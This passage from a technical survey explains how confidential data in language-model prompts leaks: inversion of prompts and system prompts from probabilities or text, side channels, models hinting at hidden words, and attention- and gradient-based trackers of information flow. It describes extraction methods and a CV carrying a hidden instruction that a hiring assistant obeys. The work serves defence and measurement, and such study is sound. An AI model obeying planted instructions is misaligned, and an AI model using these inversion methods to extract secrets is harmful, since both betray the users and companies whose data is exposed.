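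However, a fingerprint is enough to expose a short secret. An observer who has the model and knows the rest of the prompt can compute the hidden state for each of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs and see which matches. Even a rough copy of the state can be enough. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), researchers estimated hidden states from a device's electromagnetic emissions and recovered the secret word in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 short prompts that all had the same form.

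At this level of observation, the universal tag is correct. Even the state above the harmless word "hello" contains the PIN, so a company that stores or transmits such states should protect them as carefully as the prompt.

### Probabilities reveal the state

Little is lost in the step from the last hidden state to the next-token probabilities. The model scores each token i by multiplying the state h by a learned list of numbers wᵢ. Taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting the value for some reference token k removes the denominator that softmax gives them all:

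```
log p(i) − log p(k) = (wᵢ − wₖ) · h
```

Each token gives one linear equation in h, so if h has D numbers, D independent equations determine it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this and used it to shrink each set of probabilities to about D numbers without losing information. Together with injectivity, this result means that a complete and exact set of probabilities identifies the prompt in principle.

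Recovering a prompt from a model's outputs is called language model inversion. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues introduced the version that uses probabilities by training a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the distribution over the first token of the answer. PILS, the method of Nazir and colleagues, uses the distributions over many successive tokens. The table shows Nazir and colleagues' measurements of the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered word for word. The last column is for output2prompt, a 2024 method that uses only the text of the answers.

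| Type of prompt | Morris and colleagues, tuned version | PILS | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, as in the training data | 23 | 51 | 21 |
| Requests for code | 8 | 60 | 17 |
| Conversations from a safety dataset | 7 | 13 | 1 |

Later tokens help because a model tends to repeat or paraphrase parts of its prompt as the answer goes on. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert, with 33 per cent of general instructions recovered exactly. System messages, the standing instructions a company puts before the user's text, were harder still to recover. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 100, PILS scored 8 to 11 on them without extra training, compared with 79 on general instructions.

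These rates do not directly measure the risk to an access key. An inverter learns how to recover text from probabilities, but it also learns what prompts usually look like, and that does not help it recover a random string.

Withholding a model's probabilities may not be enough to keep them hidden. According to *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026), users can work out a model's exact scores from its chosen tokens if the interface lets them raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. A tracker should therefore treat both published probabilities and the ability to adjust scores as routes by which a secret can leave the system.

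### Most of the secret disappears when the model picks a word

Most observers see only text, which in systems of several cooperating agents includes the messages between them. *AgentLeak* (2026) found that in 41.7 per cent of 4,979 runs, the final output was clean but the internal messages or memory leaked. To produce text, the software reduces a distribution over perhaps 100,000 tokens to a single token, which discards most of the information about the secret.

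Suppose the PIN is one of two equally likely numbers. The model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.990 with the first and 0.991 with the second. If the software always picks the most probable word, the greeting reveals nothing about the PIN. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, whether the answer is "Hello" carries about 0.00002 bits of information about the PIN, so an observer would need around 50,000 such answers to collect one bit. An observer who could see the exact probabilities would be able to identify the PIN from a single answer.

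Recovering whole prompts from text is therefore less reliable, and results vary widely. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) also tested output2prompt on a Llama 2 chat model. It recovered 4 per cent of user prompts exactly, compared with the 21 per cent that Nazir and colleagues found for general instructions, though Ye and colleagues used different prompts and answers generated with more randomness. It recovered no system prompts exactly, but its reconstructions of them scored 91 out of 100 for similarity of meaning. Such a reconstruction may be enough for a competitor if the confidential part of the prompt is its general idea.

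Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict each previous token from the ones that follow, so that it could work back from a single answer to the prompt. Its exact-match score was 65 per cent on the small model Qwen3-0.6B Chat and 17 per cent on Llama 2 7B Chat. The first score is unlikely to be the share of prompts recovered whole, because each of those would score 100 for token overlap, making the average at least 65, and it was slightly below 64. Suhail and colleagues point out that many prompts can lead to the same answer, so a reconstruction may reproduce the model's behaviour without being the original prompt.

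### The forms a disclosure can take

An observer can learn the secret without recovering the prompt. For example, a hospital assistant's prompt might contain a patient's record, including a diagnosis of diabetes that the visitor asking the questions has no right to know.

| Form of disclosure | Example | What the visitor needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | the answer includes the word "diabetes" | nothing else |
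| Paraphrase or translation | the answer mentions a blood sugar disorder, or names the disease in Polish | the meaning of the words |
| Decision | the assistant orders the low-sugar menu | what it orders for other patients |
| Refusal or omission | the assistant declines to discuss this patient's diet but discusses everyone else's | what it normally answers |
| Accumulated hints | many answers each rule out some possibilities | all the answers together |

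A filter that searches for the word "diabetes" catches the first form and, with a good list of equivalents, some of the second. In the other three, no single sentence needs to contain the diagnosis. A refusal reveals something only if the assistant would have answered for a different record, as with the empty answer that revealed an odd PIN. Refusing such questions for every patient therefore removes the signal.

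A secret can also leave a vaguer hint by affecting the subject or tone of an unrelated text. In "Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?" (2024), Hila Gonen and colleagues named this effect semantic leakage after finding it in 13 models. They studied ordinary details in prompts, which the models had not been told to hide.

### Stories written around a secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether the same thing happens when a model is trying to keep a secret. They gave each model one of 15 words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story without specifying a subject. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and chose which one went with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. They ran about 420 trials per model and showed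 every pair in both orders because some models tend to choose the first story.

Although none of the stories contained its secret word, the reader identified the secret well above chance for five of the seven models. Claude Opus 4.6, given the secret "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens, and who says of some unnamed people, "They'll see the light." With up to 20 guesses and no list to choose from, the reader named the exact word for 45 of 210 stories.

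The researchers repeated the test with a stricter instruction to avoid any theme, image or word connected with the secret. The table shows the percentage of the time that the reader matched the story correctly.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 26 |
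| Grok 4 | 64 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 9 |

The second column looks like a success until one remembers that a perfectly kept secret would score 50. A reader who is wrong 91 per cent of the time can reverse every answer and be right 91 per cent of the time. If the reader's choice is treated as a noisy yes-or-no signal with accuracy a, the information it carries about two equally likely secrets is

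```
1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)   bits
```

GPT-5.4's stories gave away about 0.02 bits under the mild instruction and 0.57 bits under the strict one. Llama 4's gave away 0.26 bits under the mild instruction. The strict instruction thus made GPT-5.4's stories far more informative to a reader who knew to look for avoidance, but it also made the word harder to name. Readers with 20 guesses found it in only 2 of 210 cases.

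Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed how avoiding a secret can reveal it. Under the strict instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was. But it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. That story would look innocent on its own, though someone who had read the others could pick it out.

The leak depended heavily on how much freedom the model had. Readers scored between 46 and 55 per cent on short jokes, which is about chance. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke couldn't show which of those 11 it had been given. Most models' five-paragraph essays were also close to chance. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak in stories, but readers scored 83 or 84 per cent on stories by larger models from the same families. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models follow the system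 prompt more closely and write more varied stories, so a slight influence can decide between two equally good ideas.

Telling the model to concentrate on a decoy word sometimes helped hide the secret. With Llama 4, readers' recognition of the real secret fell to 51 per cent, while their recognition of the decoy was 71 per cent. This fits the researchers' explanation that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, although they did not examine the attention itself.

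The experiment probably overstates the risk for ordinary business use, because a single vivid word, a nearly empty prompt and complete freedom of subject all make the secret more likely to show in the text. With 15 nouns chosen at random from a frequency list, accuracy for the four most readable models dropped to between 60 and 70 per cent. A random access key has no theme to write about, but an assistant that drafts long reports while holding a secret that does have one, such as a planned takeover or a shortage of cash, is closer to the conditions of the test.

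### Twenty answers can identify one record in a million

Even a small leak per answer can add up over many answers. If the hospital assistant gives a yes-or-no answer that depends on the diagnosis, the answer has an entropy of at most one bit, so it can reveal at most one bit on average. The entropy reaches one bit when both answers are equally likely. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, and the assistant answers yes for patients who have it and no for everyone else, the average leak is 0.08 bits, but a yes fully reveals that the patient has the disease.

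Now suppose the visitor wants to know which of about a million records is in the prompt. Each well-chosen question splits the remaining records in half: whether the patient is a woman, whether she is over fifty, whether her birthday falls before July, and so on. After one answer, half a million records remain, and after ten, about a thousand. Since

```
2²⁰ = 1,048,576
```

twenty answers can single out one record. No answer in the series names the patient, and each of them is true of a great many people.

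*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) gives the general rule that if each answer reveals b bits on average, finding a secret S takes on the order of H(S)/b answers. Noisy answers therefore slow an observer down but don't protect the secret indefinitely. Llama 4's stories revealed 0.26 bits each. At that rate, identifying one record in a million would take at least 76 answers, compared with 20 at one bit each, and more if the answers repeated the same hints.

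### Containing a secret and disclosing it need different detectors

To tell whether something contains information about the secret, a detector has to establish whether a different secret could have changed it. The yes-or-no tag does this for hidden states and probabilities, and research on inversion largely supports it. But every later word carries the tag, so the tag can't show whether the text discloses the secret.

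Searching the text for the secret does not solve the problem either. A search for 4821 flags the number even when the model quotes it from a public price list, and it misses the disclosure in the lighthouse keeper example. Detecting disclosure requires comparing the answer with what the model would have written if the secret had been different, and accounting for what the reader already knows. It also requires tracking the total disclosed to each reader, because a detector that judges each answer separately would approve all twenty of the hospital assistant's answers.

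## Following tags along attention weights

The yes-or-no rule gives the word "Hello" the same PIN tag whether the model puts nearly all of its attention on the PIN or only a billionth. Anyone running an open model can record these attention weights, so a tracker can replace the tag with a number and scale it by the weight each time one position attends to another. The number shows more accurately where information can travel, but it doesn't establish which information the answer used.

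### What one attention weight limits

In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues work out how much a small change at a secret's position s can alter the output of one attention head at a later position t. Let x be the normalised list of numbers at s, and dx a small change to it. The matrices W_V and W_K turn x into the value vₛ and the key kₛ. The head takes a weighted average v̄ₜ of the values it reads, then applies the matrix W_O to that average.

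The change can reach t through the value or through the key. If the value changes by W_V dx, the average changes by a(t, s) times as much. If the key changes, the score that softmax gives to s changes by

```
e = (qₜ · W_K dx) / √d
```

Softmax then raises the weight on s by a(t, s)(1 − a(t, s))e and lowers the weight on every other position i by a(t, i)a(t, s)e. Multiplying each of these changes by the value at its position and adding them up gives a(t, s)(vₛ − v̄ₜ)e. The whole change in the head's output is therefore

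```
a(t, s) · W_O [ W_V dx + (vₛ − v̄ₜ) e ]
```

Both terms contain the weight a(t, s), so the change can be no larger than

```
a(t, s) · c(t, s) · ‖dx‖,    where
c(t, s) = ‖W_O‖ ( ‖W_V‖ + ‖vₛ − v̄ₜ‖ ‖qₜ‖ ‖W_K‖ / √d )
```

The double bars mean the length of a list, or the most that a matrix can stretch one.

Suppose every list is a single number and all three matrices are 1. The head reads the secret with weight 0.1, the secret's value is 5, the average is 1, and qₜ/√d is 2. Increasing x by 0.01 adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 through the value and 0.1 × (5 − 1) × 0.02 = 0.008 through the key. Here the secret acts mostly by attracting attention, so a tracker that treated the attention weights as fixed would miss most of its effect.

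The query qₜ does not add a third route from s, because position t computes qₜ from its own numbers. In the earlier example, where a secret bit steered a head towards "yes" or "no", the bit had already reached the reading position.

### From one head to the whole model

To follow the change through all the layers, Xu and colleagues start with a tag of 1 on the secret's span and 0 everywhere else. Each layer then updates the tags as follows, with the old tags on the right:

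```
tag(j) after the layer = A(j) · tag(j)  +  B(j) · Σ a(j, i) c(j, i) tag(i)
                         summing over all heads and all positions i < j
```

A(j) bounds how much the layer can amplify a change that is already at position j. B(j) does the same for changes that the attention heads bring in from other positions, which still have to pass through the feed-forward block. The constant c now also accounts for normalisation.

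Suppose the prompt is "PIN : 4821 . Say hello", each layer has one head, all the constants are 1, and both layers use these attention weights.

| Reading position | Weight on 4821 | Weight on "." | Weight on "Say" | Tag after layer 1 | Tag after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| . | 0.30 | – | – | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Say | 0.02 | 0.10 | – | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| hello | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.082 |

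The final tag on "hello" is 0.082, the sum of 0.01 from the first layer, 0.01 read directly from the PIN in the second, 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 through the full stop, and 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 through "Say". Nearly three quarters of it comes through the full stop, so a tracker that counted only the weight on the PIN would record a small part of the flow.

Xu and colleagues prove that the tag at a position is an upper bound on how strongly the numbers there respond to small changes in the secret's embeddings. If no chain of attention reads leads from the secret to that position, the response is zero. The proof applies the one-head bound layer by layer. It assumes that every layer's calculation has a derivative, that normalisation and the feed-forward block treat each position separately, and that positions affect one another only through attention. Ordinary transformers built from smooth functions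 meet these conditions. The researchers checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The result holds "to first order", so it covers small changes but may not hold when one PIN replaces another. It also applies to a recorded conversation, in which the words of the answer stay fixed. If the secret changed the first word and that word then changed the tenth, the tag on the tenth word would not include this effect.

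The yes-or-no rule only shows whether a route from the secret exists, and with full attention one always does. The numerical tag also bounds the strength of that route. But the bound can be much larger than the real effect, because its constants each assume the worst case and multiply from layer to layer. Practical trackers therefore leave out most of the constants and work with the attention weights.

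The simplest such quantity is the reading mass, the sum of the weights that a position gives to all the tokens of a span in one head. If a PIN occupies two tokens with weights of 0.03 and 0.05, its reading mass is 0.08. This measures only the direct route from the secret to the position about to produce a word. In Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues found that the direct route accounted for a median of 71 per cent of the effect of removing a span from the prompt. The invented example above, where most of the flow was indirect, is therefore possible but not typical.

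### Heavy reads that pass nothing on

A head can put nearly all its weight on a secret and still contribute nothing, for example if the matrices W_V and W_O together turn every input into zero. Two heads can also cancel each other out. Suppose a prompt contains a public note and a secret, and two heads read them as follows.

| Head | Weight on the note | Weight on the secret | What the head adds |
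|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × note + 0.4 × secret |
| B | 1 | 0 | −0.6 × note |
| Total | | | 0.4 × secret |

Both heads read the note more heavily than the secret, but only the secret affects the result. Any score that rises with the reading mass in every head ranks the note at least as high as the secret, so any alarm threshold that flags the secret also flags the note. Xu and colleagues use a version of this example to show why a tracker needs to learn what individual heads do with what they read. Sightline trains a classifier for this purpose.

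In practice, attention heads also read some tokens heavily without using what they read. Many heads put much of their weight on punctuation or on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Such tokens are called attention sinks. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, suspect that some sinks, such as full stops, collect information about the sentence before them. If so, a head that puts heavy weight on a full stop could be making no use of it, or could be reading the whole sentence efficiently.

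### Faint reads that decide the answer

A small weight doesn't prove that a read is safe either. Xu and colleagues compare a faint read to an untaken branch, and illustrate it with one head and two positions. One position holds a secret number u and has a score of βu. The other is a sink with a score of 0. The value at the secret's position pushes the output towards "yes", and the value at the sink pushes it towards "no". With β = 20, the head behaves as follows.

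| Secret u | Score of the secret | Weight on the secret | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | no |
| 1 | 20 | 0.999999998 | yes |

In the run with u = −1, the head puts almost no attention weight on the secret, so a tracker that follows attention weights would probably drop the tag. But anyone who knows how the model works can still tell from "no" that the secret is −1 and not 1, because the amount of attention the secret gets depends on its value.

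This does not contradict the bound. If u rises from −1 to −0.99, the weight grows by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the output hardly moves. The weight reaches one half only when u is 0. The bound describes the almost flat region around the recorded value, but the danger comes from a value some distance away.

Xu and colleagues found nothing this extreme in real use. They examined 11,746 cases in which Qwen3-8B's answer visibly reflected text that a program had inserted into the prompt. In every case, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads placed an attention mass of 0.01 or more on the text, and in the median case over 1,000 heads did. This is good evidence about ordinary prompts, in which nobody is trying to hide a flow, but weaker evidence about secrets that show only in what an answer leaves out. The labellers were language models that judged each case from a single answer, so they could easily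 have missed such effects.

### Erasing a memory without being read

The bound fails for models that also move information between positions by some means other than attention, such as the fading memory of a state-space layer. In simplified form, that memory changes as follows:

```
memory after token s = exp(−r(s)) · memory before  +  what token s writes
```

The token determines the fading rate r(s). Suppose the memory holds the number 1 when the model reaches a secret token. For one value of the secret, r is 0.01 and the memory keeps 0.99, while for another, r is 5 and the memory keeps only 0.007. The secret can therefore affect the output at a later position even if that position takes nothing from what the secret token wrote.

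To first order, attention has no equivalent of the fading rate in a state-space layer. A secret can draw softmax weight away from other positions, but it does so through its key, and this effect also shrinks with the attention weight a(t, s). A tracker would have to follow the fading rate separately. Omitting it could matter in Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, where 21 of the 42 layers are state-space layers and only 4 use attention.

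### Whether attention explains an answer

Researchers had argued about what attention weights mean before anyone used them to track secrets. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the words with the highest weights were the ones responsible for a prediction. The models were mainly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and use a single attention layer at the end. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction was to the word, and how much removing the word changed the prediction.

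The rankings agreed only weakly. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and sensitivity was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also often found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. One model appeared to classify a review as negative because of the word "waste", but it still classified the review as negative when they moved the attention to "was".

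In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that those substitute weights did not come from the model's own training, in which it had learned its attention together with its other parts. They also argued that another possible explanation did not make the original one false. They then gave the weights from a trained network to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the simpler model scored 0.75 out of 1 with these weights, 0.70 when it learned its own, and 0.40 when it weighted all words equally. It scored 0.50 with substitute weights that they had trained to differ from the originals. The original weights evidently contained useful information about which words mattered.

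Tracking concerns what could pass through the weights the model actually used, so it matters little whether other weights would have produced the same answer. The routing bound limits what could pass through those weights without treating attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's results are still a reason not to treat the size of a weight as the amount of use. Their sensitivity measure held the attention weights fixed, so it left out the key route, but that omission can't explain the weak agreement because removing words gave similar results.

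A better explanation may be that the recurrent networks had mixed the words together before the attention step. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers also mix words together, in every layer.

### Adding up all routes or following the best one

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace mixed information back to the original tokens. Both average the attention weights across the heads in each layer and give half the weight to the residual connection, which carries a position's own numbers forward.

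Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each route from a token to the output, then adds up the products. This is the layer-by-layer recursion with every gain set to one half. Real gains vary, so the result is an estimate and not a bound. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from the token to the output, so the narrowest pipe limits each route.

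Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a blank and measured the effect on the prediction. Last-layer weights correlated with these effects at 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a larger model that classified the tone of film reviews, all three had correlations of at most 0.14 with the model's sensitivity to each word. Flow also requires a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimated that doubling the prompt length multiplies the computation by sixteen, and *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments because of the computation required.

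Their models had no causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in models that had one. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) shows that this bias is serious. In a model with 28 layers, information can take 28 routes from the token just before the answer, but about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. Even if each route is very weak, a method that adds them up will favour the earlier token. In three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tested tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. A company's confidential instructions usually come at the start of a prompt, so a tracker based on attention flow would flag them whatever the answer was.

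RIFT looks for the single strongest route. It treats each step as an electrical resistor whose resistance is one divided by the step's weight, adds up the resistance along each route, and keeps the route with the lowest total. Staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 per layer. Jumping to another position adds 4 if the attention weight is 0.5, and 200 if it is 0.01, so one jump with a low attention weight is enough to make a route's total high. A standard shortest-path calculation scores every token at once.

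Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing individual tokens with random alternatives and measuring the change in the answer. No method can predict these effects perfectly, because two random replacements of the same token have somewhat different effects. The table shows the results for 128 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Method | Correlation with the effect of one replacement | Time to score a whole prompt |
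|---|---|---|
| A different replacement of each token | 0.65 | 4.4 or 11.4 seconds, depending on the model |
| RIFT | 0.62 | 1.3 milliseconds |
| Attention rollout | 0.29 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Attention flow | 0.12 | about 73 seconds |

In every test, the best route for the token that contained the answer was a single jump in at least 94 per cent of prompts. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that most of the flow is direct. The tests were narrow, though. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. RIFT would also fail on the faint-read example, where a weight of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ gives a resistance of nearly a billion. And it needs the attention weights from every layer, which the fastest attention software does not store.

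### Choosing which reads to count

RIFT averages the attention weights of the heads in each layer, but some heads are much better than others at showing which words the model used. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a small model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report. One head attended to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while others attended mostly to apparently unrelated words.

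The AT2 method learns a coefficient for each attention head. To score a piece of the prompt, it averages the total attention weight each head gives that piece over the words of the answer, multiplies each average by the head's coefficient, and adds up the results. It learns the coefficients by removing random parts of 2,000 training prompts, 32 times each, and finding the values that best predict how the probability of the original answer changes. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

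Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 by removing the pieces it ranked highest and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. It did about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra runs per answer. It also worked on a model where a plain average over heads was unreliable. But AT2 learns from the effects of removal, so it will tend to give too little weight to any flow that removal does not reveal.

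AttnTrace deals with a different problem, which is that passages pushing the model towards the same answer share its attention. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the weight that any one of the responsible tokens can receive. When m tokens have identical keys, the limit is 1/m. A secret that appears in five places may therefore seem barely read in each. A tracker can add up the reading mass over all five copies only if it has tagged them all.

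AttnTrace works even when the locations of the copies are unknown. It repeatedly keeps a random 40 per cent of the passages, runs the model on each selection together with the original answer, and records the attention weights from the answer to each passage. For each passage, it uses only the five tokens with the highest weights, so that a long stretch of irrelevant words does not dilute an important one. It then averages the scores over 30 selections.

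Wang and colleagues tested the method on planted text that had caused a model to give a wrong answer. In one test, each method had to pick five suspect passages from a large set. TracLLM, included for comparison, reruns the model on many combinations of passages.

| Method | Share of picked passages that were planted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 75% | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 66% | 1.5 |
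| TracLLM | 80% | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 95% | 8.1 |

AT2 did worse than a plain average here but better in another test, where the planted text was instructions to the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads differ between tasks. The test suits an investigation after an attack, when the investigator already knows that something in the prompt caused the answer. A secrecy monitor has to decide whether any secret information flowed into the answer, and a method that always picks five passages can't be used to decide that.

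Wang and colleagues also used a small Llama model to trace answers from closed models such as GPT-5, whose attention weights outsiders cannot see. The Llama model still found about 90 per cent of the planted passages. Its attention weights are evidence about how the closed model processed the text, but the routing bound applies only to the model that produced them.

### Deciding which tags an agent's action receives

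*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies attention scores to the tool calls of agents. The agent first drafts its next action. The tracker then runs the conversation and the draft through a small open model and multiplies each attention weight by how sensitive the draft's probability is to that weight. The result estimates how much less likely the draft would become if a given token were hidden. A small neural network uses these scores to predict which parts of the conversation the action depends on, and it was right 81 per cent of the time on test data.

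The action receives the combined tags of the parts that the network selects. RTBAS then hides everything whose tag is more restrictive than this combined tag and has the agent produce the action again. If the network wrongly marks a secret as irrelevant, the agent usually loses access to it and may fail at its task, but it cannot copy the secret into an untagged action. This makes hiding the secret considerably safer than only dropping its tag. A narrow channel remains because the network processes the secret when selecting what to hide, so the selection can depend on the secret.

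Zhong and colleagues tested privacy on 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. RTBAS with attention scores asked the user for unnecessary confirmation in 16 per cent of tasks, compared with 30 per cent for a system that asked about every action. It also failed to ask when it should have in 11 per cent of tasks. It was less good at identifying exactly which kinds of private data an action used, getting the full set right for 57 per cent of actions, about the same as a tracker that tagged every action with everything. A version that used another language model to judge the dependencies got the full set right for 70 per cent.

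The second run also makes the method slower and more expensive. On a set of banking tasks, RTBAS with attention scores averaged 8.7 seconds per task, compared with 4.4 for the unprotected agent, and cost nearly twice as much.

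## Measuring flow by the output's sensitivity to the secret

An attention head can attend heavily to a secret and pass none of it on, so a more direct test is to change the secret slightly and see how much the output changes. The derivative of the output with respect to the secret measures this. It accounts for everything the model does in between, including cases where two heads cancel each other out or a layer doesn't use the previous layer's output.

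### Derivatives as tags in ordinary programs

Security researchers first tried derivatives on ordinary programs. The derivative of `copy - copy` with respect to the PIN is 1 − 1 = 0, so a tracker that used derivatives would avoid the false tag that the usual propagation rule produces.

Most programs work in discrete steps and have no useful derivatives, so in *Neutaint*, She, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a neural network as a substitute. They ran a program on many inputs, recorded the values that reached its sinks, and trained a small network to predict those values from the input. The network's derivatives then showed which input bytes most influenced each sink. On six real programs, this method identified the influential bytes with 68 per cent accuracy, 10 per cent better than the next-best tracker, and its runtime overhead was about 40 times lower. The method was mainly meant for finding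 bugs, which requires knowing only the most influential bytes. To protect secrets, a tracker must also account for bytes with little influence and for any difference between the network and the program.

A language model already computes its probabilities from embeddings in differentiable steps, so no imitation of it is needed. Štorek and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Neutaint, used this to define Geometric Information Flow (GIF).

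### From a small nudge to a number of bits

Calculating the mutual information between a real secret and an output requires a list of all the values the secret could have had, with their probabilities. GIF avoids needing this list by adding random noise to the secret's embeddings and measuring how much the next token reveals about the noise.

Let x be the embeddings of the secret's span, written as one long list of numbers, and let π(x) be the next-token distribution that results. The noise U is drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ in every direction, and Y is the token the software picks from the perturbed distribution. The flow is

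```
I(U; Y) = H(average of π(x + U)) − average of H(π(x + U))
```

where H is entropy and both averages run over the noise. If the noise never changes the distribution, the two terms are equal and the flow is zero. Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a large model, so GIF approximates them for small noise.

The approximation starts with the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to every number in the span. A small change u to those numbers moves the hidden state by about Ju. The output head multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, so the tokens' scores change by about WJu.

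A change in the scores does not always change the probabilities. If every score rises by the same amount, softmax returns the same distribution as before. The Fisher information of the softmax allows for this:

```
F = diag(p) − p pᵀ
```

Here p is the list of next-token probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with p on its diagonal. For a change δ in the scores, δᵀFδ is the variance of δ across the tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero when all the scores change by the same amount.

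Putting the pieces together gives a matrix M that measures how visible each nudge is in the output:

```
M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J
```

For a small nudge u, ½uᵀMu is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions with and without the nudge, a standard measure of how easily an observer could tell them apart. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, had already used this matrix to find out which words of a prompt shape a prediction. GIF gives it a security meaning by treating it as a noisy communication channel, which multiplies U by a matrix A with AᵀA = M and adds standard normal noise. The mutual information of such a channel has an exact formula, and this is the GIF score:

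```
GIF = ½ log₂ det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)
```

Each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of M and gives the output's sensitivity in one of a set of independent directions. Directions that do not affect the output have an eigenvalue of zero and add nothing.

In an example from Štorek and colleagues, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the hiring assistant follows it. The hidden instruction scores 82 bits, the employer's own hiring criteria 27, and the remaining text 16. These scores depend on the choice of τ, and long spans tend to score higher because every extra token adds directions in which to nudge the span. The scores do not measure how much of each text the recommendation reveals.

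### What the soundness theorem covers

Štorek and colleagues proved that GIF is locally sound, meaning that

```
I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ)    as τ → 0
```

where o(τ) stands for an error that shrinks faster than τ does. The proof first compares each perturbed distribution with the unperturbed one instead of with the average, which can only make the flow look larger. It then replaces each divergence with ½uᵀMu, whose average over the noise is half of τ times the trace of M, the sum of its eigenvalues. The final step shows that this differs from the GIF score by an amount of order τ². The proof assumes that, close to the prompt, the error in approximating the hidden state's movement by Ju is at most proportional to the square of the nudge's length.

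The researchers checked all of this mathematics in Lean under the stated assumption. The check does not verify that a particular model satisfies the assumption, or that a tracker's software computes M correctly. Xu and colleagues later extended the Lean code to connect GIF with attention. They proved that the local flow is at most a constant times the square of the tag that travels along the attention weights, again up to an error that vanishes for small noise.

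The theorem is only local. It gives no value for the error at any particular τ, so a score of 0.1 bits does not prove that at most 0.1 bits can flow. A nudged embedding also lies between words, so it does not correspond to any text. Like the bound on attention, the theorem does not cover the much larger jump from one PIN to another. This is a serious gap for confidentiality, because an observer usually wants to know which of several possible secrets the prompt contains. The theorem also leaves out the secret's effect through words the model has already written.

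### Estimating the score without the full matrix

Computing J in full takes one backward pass through the model for each number in the hidden state. That would be 2,880 passes for GPT OSS 120B and 5,376 for Gemma 4 31B, for every output token. The working system therefore reports an estimate of the trace of M instead of the GIF score. The substitution is safe in one respect, because with natural logarithms

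```
½ log det(I + τM) ≤ (τ/2) trace(M)
```

so the exact trace gives a figure at least as high as the exact score.

The trace of M is easy to estimate because zᵀMz equals it on average when z is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1) has trace 4. If each entry of z is 1 or −1 at random, zᵀMz is 6 when the two signs agree and 2 when they differ, so the average is 4. For a language model, the software can compute Mz without writing out M. It pushes z forward through the model's derivatives, multiplies by W, F and Wᵀ, and sends the result back with one backward pass.

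The system uses a refinement called Hutch++, which needs fewer random lists because it handles the most sensitive directions separately. According to its error formula, 181 such products are enough to estimate the trace to within 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability. Štorek and colleagues assume this formula, which comes from earlier work, because nobody has proved it in Lean.

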